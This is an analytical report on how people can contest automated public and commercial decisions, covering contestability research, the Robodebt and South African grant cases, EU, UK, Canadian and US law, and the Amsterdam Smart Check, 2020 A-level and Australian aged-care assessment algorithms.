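Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestability. Recourse means changing something about oneself to get a better decision next time, and it assumes that the original decision was sound. Contestability means having information that supports a demand to revoke the decision. Advice to gain another year's experience may help a rejected job applicant plan, but it gives them no grounds for complaint. Grounds for complaint usually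 involve things that people cannot change, such as race or age, so an explanation designed for recourse will tend to omit those things.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use a formal model to work out what would justify reversing a decision. In the case of the benefits office, let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a claim with details *x* contains an error, and let *t* be the office's cut-off for flagging claims. By its own standards, the office should flag the claim if *p*(*x*) is greater than *t*. But it has only a model's estimate of *p* and its own record of *x*, and either may be wrong. Even the true probability can mislead in a single case, since a claim with a 30% chance of containing an error usually contains none.

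The payday explanation does reveal a fault. If paydays are irrelevant, the Thursday claim and the Friday claim should get the same result, so the model must be wrong about one of them. But it may be wrong about the Friday claim, which it should perhaps have flagged too. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other common kinds of explanation. Even when the person is right about what should matter, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model is wrong about this case or a similar one, as most models are.

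They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

- **Conflicting models.** Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose the office trains 100 models that differ only in such choices and perform equally well, and 70 of them flag a claim while 30 do not. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong. Unless the office has some reason to prefer the model it happened to pick, there is at least a 30% chance that its decision is wrong.
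- **Wrong details.** The claimant proves that the office recorded the wrong earnings, and the model gives a different result with the right ones.
- **Overruling evidence.** The claimant produces facts that the model never considers. A student whom software accuses of cheating, for example, might show earlier drafts of the essay.

All of these grounds hold an organisation to its own standards. That makes them practical, because most disputes never reach a court and an organisation should find it hard to reject an argument based on its own rules. But it also limits the faults they can expose. If past investigators misread the rules on irregular earnings, all 100 models will learn the misreading and may agree unanimously. A claimant who corrects a wrong figure and asks the office to run the model again relies on the model being right. So people can win on any of these grounds without challenging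 a hidden assumption. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that they leave aside challenges to the decision maker's principles.

Huang and Grote are somewhat more optimistic about counterfactual explanations, mainly because they think the explanations need only provide enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision, not to overturn it. If an employer's model would have offered someone an interview had they been white, that is surely enough for a review. An error somewhere nearby could also justify a review, though not a reversal, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to.

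Getting the right explanation is difficult because an organisation that expects a dispute has an incentive to choose one that makes it look good. It also can't easily provide every explanation, because traits can affect a result in combination. A person might have received the same result if they had been white, or if they had been a man, but a different result if they had been a white man. Two such traits give three combinations to check, and ten traits with two values each would give 1,023.

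Both papers therefore favour letting people query the model themselves. Stewart does too, and would allow up to 50 attempts. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. A red team would run the same matched-pair test, but here the person affected chooses what to vary. For fraud detection, where open access might help cheats, Stewart would let licensed representatives run the tests. Stewart reports no trial of the scheme and accepts that many people would need professional help to use it.

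### Robodebt

Good evidence can win an appeal without changing the system, as happened under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The government's welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records gave only yearly totals. Unless people supplied better information, the agency treated the total as if they had earned it in equal fortnightly amounts over the period shown in the tax record. That period was often the whole year, even if the job had been shorter.

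The average is right only if earnings are steady. Someone might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and spend the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. If the tax record shows the job as covering the whole year, averaging puts those earnings at $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar above $100, this produces an apparent overpayment of $200 a fortnight, which adds up to a debt of $2,600 over the 13 fortnights on benefits.

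People could appeal, and some won by producing old payslips. These wins corrected one person's figures at a time but did not change the use of averaging. But in several cases in 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. His rulings rejected the hidden assumption behind the scheme, yet the scheme continued for more than two years.

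The structure of the appeals explains much of this. Carney sat in the tribunal's first tier, where a ruling settled one person's debt and did not bind the agency in other cases. The tribunal generally did not publish these rulings, so other claimants' advisers could not easily learn that the argument had worked. The agency could have appealed to the upper tier but did not, and so avoided a public ruling on the method. Losing an occasional case cost the agency much less than giving up averaging would have, especially as the government had budgeted for the money it expected to recover.

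Most people who received a debt notice never appealed. Those who did had to find payslips that were sometimes years old, or argue about the law without a lawyer. Even suing did not guarantee a ruling. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt to zero. That November, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was not valid, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

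Stewart lists Robodebt as a single success, dated 2023, with full access to evidence. That fairly describes how it ended, but the decisive argument had already succeeded six years earlier, for a few people at a time. A count of successes reveals little about this kind of delay.

### The South African grant case

Two South African groups challenged the rules of the Social Relief of Distress grant rather than decisions about individual applicants. The grant began in May 2020 as temporary help for people with almost no income, and now pays R370 a month (about US$23). In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes how the grant's applicants are vetted. Regulations introduced in April 2022 required people to apply online, and the agency running the grant checked them automatically against bank accounts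 and government databases. In many cases it treated the result as final.

The bank check assumed that money arriving in an account was income, but a deposit might be a loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else. Like Robodebt's averaging, the check treated a convenient record as a fact about what a person had to live on, and more accurate computing would not have fixed that mistake.

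The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and has since risen to about 8 million. Gaffley links the fall to the new application process, but some former recipients may no longer have qualified, so the fall doesn't show how many people were wrongly refused.

Appeals offered little protection. Applicants could appeal only online, and the High Court later found that the process repeated the same flawed checks. Lawyers for the two groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign #PayTheGrants, argued that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that the agency rejected 99% of appeals. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports both figures, which are the litigants' claims and not court findings. If they are roughly right, anyone who estimated the error rate from successful appeals would have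 put it at 1% rather than 33%. A reviewer who consults the same database as the original system will reach the same answer, right or wrong, so 99% of appeals could fail either because the original decisions were almost always right or because the appeals could not detect errors.

The institute began its case in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Business Day's *Treasury's austerity resolve put to test after SRD court ruling* (2025) reports that the court also set aside the government's interpretation of "income" and "financial support". The bank check was based on that interpretation, which an individual appeal could not easily have challenged. The judge ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the grant and the income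 limit over time. Fasken's *Breaking barriers* (2025) explains that rejected applicants would also be able to present new evidence on appeal.

The government appealed the judgment, raising both legal and financial objections. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. The judges questioned whether online applications shut out people who cannot afford a phone. The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment. It had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reported that the government had put its planned replacement for the grant on hold until the court ruled.

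The case has exposed the premise in public, but no final ruling has found it unlawful. A ruling for the groups could change the rules for millions of people, including those who never appealed. But the case began more than three years ago, and it took two organised groups with lawyers to bring it. Someone whose application failed because of a loan from a relative could hardly have brought such a case.

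### What pooled appeals can reveal

An agency does not have to wait for a lawsuit to look for patterns. Say the benefits office refuses 1,000 claims in a year and hears 100 appeals, of which 40 succeed. A caseworker who handles one appeal at a time sees 40 unrelated mistakes. Putting them together gives a different picture:

| | Appeals | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 50 | 30 | 60% |
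| Steady earnings | 50 | 10 | 20% |

People with irregular earnings might simply have better advisers, so the gap alone does not prove that the office is misreading the rules. The reasons for the reversals are more informative. If 25 of the 30 successful appeals were decided on the same regulation, the office should check how its investigators have been reading it, and then check the labels those investigators produced. Pooled appeals can thus reveal a faulty premise behind errors in single cases. This works only if the people hearing the appeals apply the regulation themselves instead of repeating the original check.

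The office would still know nothing about the 900 people who did not appeal. It could find out by reviewing a random sample of their cases afresh. The Medicare Advantage figures don't show what share of unappealed denials were wrong, but reviewers could estimate it in the same way. If they examined 400 randomly chosen unappealed denials and found that 20% were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 16% and 24%. That estimate would be precise enough to distinguish between the three rows of the earlier table, and it would require reviewing only 400 of the 3.6 million unappealed denials.

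Published figures are often too coarse for this sort of analysis. Medicare Advantage insurers report totals without specifying which treatments they refused or why they reversed their decisions, so 380,000 reversals cannot show which rule needs changing. Massachusetts obtained more detail in 2025, when it required insurers in its private market to submit prior authorization data for each type of service. KFF reports that the state then banned prior authorization for many services, including some, such as physical therapy, for which insurers had received many requests and approved most of them. Thousands of approvals suggest that a check rarely changes anything, which a single approval cannot show. The state used data on requests and approvals rather than appeals, but the same reasoning applies to appeals.

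Even a careful analysis of appeals will miss an assumption that the appeal body shares with the system, and it is useful only if someone reads it. Finding the fault in Robodebt required no statistics, because several tribunal rulings had given much the same legal reason against it. The royal commission recommended a system for identifying first-tier decisions that raise significant legal issues, bringing them to senior lawyers' attention and publishing them.

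## What rights of challenge does the law give?

A tribunal hearing a Robodebt appeal could cancel one person's debt, but it could not order the agency to stop averaging everyone else's income. Laws elsewhere have similar limits, but they differ in who can bring a challenge and when, what information the challenger has, and what the challenger can win.

### The GDPR and two credit-scoring cases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also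 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic behind it.

The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word seemed to let companies avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to someone else. When a German woman was refused a loan, she asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and argued that any decision was the lender's. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could not get an explanation from either company, since the lender does not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency denies having made a decision.

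The court went further in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the person must get an understandable explanation of how the check used their data. A formula is not enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be. Huang and Grote argued that this kind of explanation can help people plan without giving them grounds for complaint. The court also ruled that a company cannot withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. It must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

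Both cases began with one person's complaint and changed the law for credit agencies across the EU, so individual rights can have wide effects. But neither judgment dealt with whether the scores measured people's ability to pay, or whether a phone company needs a credit check for a €10 contract.

The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to be high-risk. The assessment must cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and the organisation must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". This comes close to critical review, but the organisation itself judges what is appropriate and generally does not have to publish the assessment.

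Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed replacing its prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with a more permissive rule, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft by the member states had apparently dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations over the final text come next. The existing article applies until those negotiations end.

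### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists many of these systems, including those used for credit scoring, hiring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. According to *Article 27*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, this duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect and what harm it might do. They must also explain their plans for human oversight and complaints, then send the results to a regulator.

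Nothing on this list requires the organisation to consider whether it needs the system or whether something else would work better. A benefits office could complete the assessment without noticing that its form has a badly worded question about rent. The Act's preamble suggests involving affected groups and independent experts, but Article 27 does not require it and gives nobody outside the organisation a right to object. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that member states can demand more.

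An amending law of July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, lets organisations meet part of the duty by referring to their data protection assessment. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine rights organisations accept that this could avoid duplication but fear that some organisations will cite the data protection assessment and skip the rest. They point out that most of these assessments focus on data security. The concern is reasonable, although a proper data protection assessment includes a test of necessity, which Article 27 lacks.

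The Omnibus also postponed Article 27 by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 86 of the AI Act lets someone significantly affected by a decision ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that an official makes based on the system's output. It provides only an explanation, so anyone who wants the decision reversed must use another law. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and AlgoSoc suggests that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

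It is not yet clear who can use Article 86. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems is worded to cover the whole Act. A bank could therefore argue that it owes no explanation for a credit model it already uses. The outcome would depend on how a court reads these provisions together.

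The Act's widest right, in Article 85, lets any person or organisation complain to a regulator if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, whether or not a decision has affected them (Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the text). The regulator must take the complaint into account. So a campaign group could report a benefits agency that had skipped its assessment, but not one that had completed the assessment and launched a bad system.

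### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the near-prohibition in Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that organisations can now generally automate significant decisions on any lawful basis if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Since 5 February 2026, the safeguards in Article 22C have given people the right to receive information about a decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions do not apply retroactively.

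*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that Article 22C does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influences them. It therefore probably does not cover DWP's advances model, at least for the high-scoring requests that an employee approves or declines. The employee may be a real safeguard, but the claimant has no right under Article 22C to learn about the model that sent the request to that employee.

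Huq thinks an older rule could fill some of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the right legal question. Huq argues that an official who relies on AI should therefore inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. This would let a court examine the system itself. But such a challenge is hard to win, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Huq also proposes this use of the duty without reporting a court that has adopted it.

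Equality law has already supported a challenge to an algorithmic system by someone who had not suffered a bad decision from it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant, Ed Bridges, had been near the cameras but had not been arrested or misidentified. He could bring the challenge because the police had a duty to consider equality before they acted.

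### Canada, New York City and Minnesota

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers an earlier stage of a system's development than the European rules do. It applies to federal departments, even when software only assists an official. Before launch, a department completes a published questionnaire, which covers whether it considered alternatives to automation and what would happen without the system. The answers help to place the system at one of four impact levels. For all but the lowest level, outside experts must review the system, and the department must publish their review or a plain-language summary before launch. After a decision, the department must tell people how they can challenge it.

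These questions are worth answering before a system is built, but the department answers them itself and chooses the experts, who may come from another government body. People affected by the system have no right to take part. The directive is government policy, not a statute, so a department that ignores it is accountable to the government, and a claimant who wants to sue usually has to rely on another law.

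New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit of certain hiring and promotion software within the year before an employer uses it. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race and ethnicity. If a tool selects 20% of men and 12% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 12/20, or 0.6. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require evidence that the tool identifies people who would be good at the job. A tool that rewarded a confident voice could get a perfect ratio even if confidence had nothing to do with the work.

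Few employers have published audit reports or notices. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required disclosures from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs does. An outsider therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rules. The city's own checks have not solved this problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential cases.

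Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, gives people stronger rights over individual decisions. If a company profiles someone to make a significant decision about them, such as one about housing or insurance, that person can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data used. Where feasible, the company must also explain what the person could have done to get a different result. If the data were wrong, the person can have the data corrected and the decision reevaluated. This gives legal force to the "wrong details" ground that Freiesleben and colleagues describe, but someone whose data are accurate has no right to a new decision just because the model is bad. The Act does not cover government agencies, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

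### One decision or the whole system

| Law | Who can challenge or review | When | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The person affected | After a decision | How the system used their data | Human review of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The organisation assesses itself | Before first use | A regulator receives the results | No remedy for people affected |
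| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | After a decision | The system's role and the decision's main elements | An explanation |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | The person affected | After a decision | Information about the decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Canada's directive | Experts, then the person affected | Before launch, then after a decision | Experts examine the system; the person gets an explanation | A published review, then existing appeals |
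| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Before use, then yearly | Selection rates by group | Publication; fines for skipping steps |
| Minnesota's privacy act | The person affected | After a decision | The reason and the data used | A new decision if the data were wrong |

People affected by a system get most of their rights after it has made a decision about them. The organisation, its experts or an auditor carries out the earlier checks. None of the seven lets a claimant object to a system's purpose before launch and insist on an answer. Regulators and courts can sometimes stop a whole system, as in the facial recognition case, but a challenger must first show that it breaks a legal rule.

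There are decent reasons for this. Agencies run many systems, and most people can think of some objection to a fraud check. If anyone could demand a hearing on any system, a few determined opponents could take up the time of staff who would otherwise be fixing errors. Investigating benefit fraud at all is also a political choice, for which ministers answer to voters, and judges have no special skill in making it. EU lawmakers used a related argument to postpone the high-risk rules. They said that standards and national regulators were not ready, and that keeping the original date risked a large increase in costs (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

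Organisations also want to know when a question is settled. A hospital that has bought an approved system needs some assurance that it can keep using it, which the exemption for older systems is meant to provide. A company may refuse to sell to an agency if any objector can obtain its model, because the objector could be a competitor.

Leaving a bad premise in place also creates work, which weakens the argument about workload. If each of the benefits office's 850 needless investigations takes three hours, together they take 2,550 hours a year. A pre-launch hearing that took 500 hours would save at least that much time within a year if it prevented a fifth of them. Many hearings would prevent none, so it would make sense to reserve them for systems that affect a lot of people or can do serious harm.

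EDRi points out that exempting older systems for the sake of legal certainty encourages companies to launch before the deadline. It argues that timely guidance would have given them more certainty than a delay. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment shows that a court can examine trade secrets without publishing them. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports recommendations from a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, proposes that public agencies' purchasing contracts stop suppliers from using secrecy to block challenges. It would also require agencies to notify the public before they decide to adopt AI, and to consider contestability from the time they decide whether to automate.

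Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that reviews should be able to correct rules as well as outcomes. An agency could allow this without giving objectors a veto. It could publish a system's purpose, the alternatives it considered and the errors it expects, accept objections for 60 days and answer the main ones with reasons. A court would then check only whether the agency had taken these steps, and would leave the policy to the agency.

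US agencies already follow a procedure much like this when they make regulations, though they do not always treat new software as a regulation. In Arkansas, disabled people sued after an algorithm cut their hours of home care, and in 2018 a judge barred the state from using it because the state had not given proper public notice of the change. The claimants did not have to prove that the algorithm had miscalculated anyone's hours.

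## What happened when critics were consulted, and when they were shut out?

Arkansas neglected its duty to hear objections before a launch, but even an agency that meets such a duty is free to reject the objections. Amsterdam asked a council of welfare recipients about its fraud model, then tried the model out although the council advised against it. England's exam regulator wanted outside statisticians to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they refused. The Australian government didn't consult care providers or advocates for older people before it stopped its trained assessors from overruling an algorithm.

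### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were choosing them at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Even a needless investigation can delay a payment, and officials may demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected the model to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

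The model scored each applicant on 15 pieces of information, such as their assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, or postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The developers chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each item adds to a score. A high score flagged an application for staff to review. The city explained in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision.

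The project depended on two hidden assumptions. Like the invented benefits office, the city assumed that past investigators' findings were reliable, and it trained the model on 3,400 of their cases. It also assumed that scoring every applicant was an acceptable way to find the few whose applications were wrong.

The Participation Council objected to both. This was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and after two more meetings, it advised the city in March 2022 to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, a site that documents the city's projects, lists the council's reasons. Members thought it was discriminatory to treat someone's age as a sign of fraud. They also thought it was disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities, and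 they saw too little democratic control over the city's algorithms.

The council said in its letter that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would score 970 honest people in every 1,000 to find 30 dishonest ones. The city could partly answer this objection, because the model looked for serious errors of any kind, not only fraud, and caseworkers already read every application. But accuracy figures could not settle whether the benefits justified scoring everyone, because that is a question about privacy and trust.

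The council could only advise. The city used fewer variables and removed age, but it rejected the council's advice to stop, and the council took no further part. Other reviewers, including the city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, had approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have supported it, because members felt so strongly about the benefits system. He may be right, as one member recalls that they "distrusted it from the start". If members would have objected to any model, their objection is weak evidence against this one, though their reasons could still be good.

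Two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts tested the first version of the model. They wanted the wrongful flag rate to be the same for every group. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It had no information about nationality or gender, so it must have picked up the differences through other details. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found their mistakes affected Dutch nationals and women more.

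The analysts then reweighted the training data. Suppose 400 of 1,000 past investigations involved people with a non-Western nationality, and investigators found serious errors in 240 of those (60%) but in only 260 of the other 600 (43%). In a standard version of the technique, each of the 240 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 260 as 1.15. After matching changes to the cases without errors, both groups appear to have a 50% error rate. The technique doesn't require anyone to reread the files, so if investigators had misjudged some of the 240, their mistakes would stay in the data and count for less.

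| Who chose the applications | Whom they wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, on past data | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals about equally |
| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

Reweighting seemed to work, and internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, was unconvinced. He warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The city nevertheless started a pilot in spring 2023. Its elected council learned of the plan only in March, the month the city had intended to begin.

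The pilot scored nearly 1,600 real applications while employees reviewed the same ones. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at picking out the applications that deserved attention. It was also biased in the opposite direction from the first version. For Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, journalists sent their own tests to city officials, who ran them on the confidential records and returned only totals. The tests showed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had never checked for.

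The account from the city's side, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable to the pilot. According to that account, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and the test for bias was inconclusive. It gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports published its analysis, so the journalists' version is easier to check. In both versions, the city could not rule out discrimination. Doing so would have been difficult with a pilot of this size. If 1,500 of the applicants had valid claims, half of them women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the women and 12% of the men, the results would be compatible with no real difference, and also with a gap of more than six percentage points.

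In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped it because he could not be certain it did not discriminate. The elected council endorsed his decision on 17 April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected.

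The Participation Council had asked whether the city should score people at all, but the technical tests were based on the assumption that it should. They measured how the harm of wrongful flags fell on different groups, so even a perfect result would not have answered the objection about proportionality. Council members had also long said that the existing process was discriminatory, and the test on caseworkers supported that claim.

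But the council could not have known what the pilot would find. It feared discrimination in general and did not predict that Dutch nationals and women would be the ones disadvantaged. Only new applications could show that a correction that worked on old cases would fail on live ones. If the city had taken the advice in March 2022, it would have saved money and spared some applicants, but it might never have tested its caseworkers.

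### England's A-level grades in 2020

Universities in England choose students largely on their A-levels, exams that most take at 18. The government cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic and told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For all but small groups, Ofqual's model then used the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive:

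share of students getting a grade = school's past share + *r* × (share predicted for this year's students − share predicted for past students)

The predictions came from exams that students had taken at about 16, and *r* is the proportion of this year's students with those results. Suppose 10% of a school's past maths students got an A\*, the top grade. Their earlier results had predicted 8%, and the earlier results of this year's students predict 12%. If everyone this year has earlier results (*r* = 1), the model awards an A\* to 10 + (12 − 8) = 14% of them. In a year group of 50, the grade goes to the seven students whom the teachers ranked highest.

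The model relies on an unstated assumption that a school's past results show what its current students would have achieved. An outstanding student could miss out on an A\* because nobody at the school had earned one before. The assumption is also less reliable for smaller groups. If each student in a class of 20 has a 10% chance of an A\*, the class will average two a year, and a model based on that average will award two every year. But the class would actually earn none in about one year in eight, and four or more slightly more often than that.

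The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, raised concerns with Ofqual in early May and with a parliamentary committee on 8 June. It published a further warning on 6 August, a week before results day. The society's *RSS EPAG Statement on Grade Adjustment in 2020 Examinations in the UK* (2020) pointed out that schools' results vary from year to year, especially in small subjects. Teachers' rankings were also uncertain, particularly in the middle of a class, and the model took too little account of that. The society wanted Ofqual to collect each student's coursework, mock exam marks and earlier results, which might have allowed adjustments for individuals.

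The society accepted that teachers' grades would be too generous without some adjustment and that ordinary exams also measure knowledge imperfectly. It did not oppose using an algorithm, but mostly wanted an open discussion of the choices involved before anyone received a grade. It argued that people could reasonably disagree about one of those choices, anchoring grades to past results.

The society had also offered Ofqual two of its fellows as advisers. Ofqual asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and on 13 May the society wrote back with questions about the terms. It asked, for instance, whether Ofqual would keep minutes that the public could request, so that any dissent would be on record. Ofqual replied 51 days later, and the fellows never took part.

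The two sides argued about this publicly after the results came out. Ofqual (2020) insisted that the agreement did not stop anyone from commenting on the model and covered only confidential information shared within the advisory group, so that members could speak freely and see unpublished analysis. Ofqual released details of the model on results day, and from then on members could discuss whatever it had published. It also called the society's complaint unfair to the experts who had signed.

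The Royal Statistical Society (2020) agreed in reply that members could have discussed the published method. It objected that they would have had to keep quiet for five years about anything unpublished, including how Ofqual weighed one aim against another and who set the limit on grade inflation. The society also denied that the July email had answered its questions, because the email offered general assurances and did not discuss the terms.

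Both descriptions of the agreement could be accurate. Ofqual was defending people's freedom to criticise the finished model, while the society wanted the freedom to explain how the model was chosen. The second freedom matters more for finding hidden assumptions, because a published formula shows that past results counted heavily, but not which alternatives Ofqual rejected or why.

Ofqual used the model despite the warnings. On 13 August it lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Many students lost university places, and students protested. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way and let students have their teachers' grades unless the model had given them a higher one. The share of grades at A or A\* rose to well over a third, from about a quarter in 2019. The reversal dropped the assumption about schools' past results, but it also left uncorrected the generous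 grading that the society had said needed adjusting.

It is hard to say what the two fellows would have changed. Ofqual already had outside experts who accepted its terms, and the model went ahead anyway. The instruction to hold down grade inflation came from a minister, and two more statisticians could hardly have overruled it. They might have improved how the model handled small classes or uncertain rankings. Publishing the method in June might have done more, because schools could have worked through examples and found the students it would hurt. In 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, found that the exam bodies had not exposed their methods to the widest possible range of experts.

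### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Since 1 November 2025, older Australians who want government-funded care at home have applied through Support at Home. An assessor interviews them, by phone in about a quarter of cases, and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then places them in a funding class, and another determines how urgent their case is. The funding algorithm uses information about what a person can do, how far their existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their care more complex.

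Assessors can add notes in their own words and use them to write a support plan, but the algorithm doesn't use them. The assumption is that two people with the same answers to the standard questions need the same funding. That will often be true, but it fails when the form doesn't cover something important about a person, or when their condition is changing quickly, as with motor neurone disease, which can disable somebody within months.

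*What are human assessors good for*, published in The Medical Republic, reports that officials told a Senate inquiry that assessors could override an early version of the tool in a small 2022 trial, where actors played the people being assessed. A national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments, which the consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed. Its report is among documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would run alongside funding decisions. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before using it to determine funding. Its brief did not include whether the algorithm could do without a human decision-maker.

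The government removed the override in its 2024–25 budget. Instructions issued just before the launch let assessors depart from the algorithm's result only to recommend short-term programmes or residential care. Assessors recommending ongoing help at home had to accept the class the algorithm produced. The department also planned to monitor overrides and follow up with organisations that used them outside these limits.

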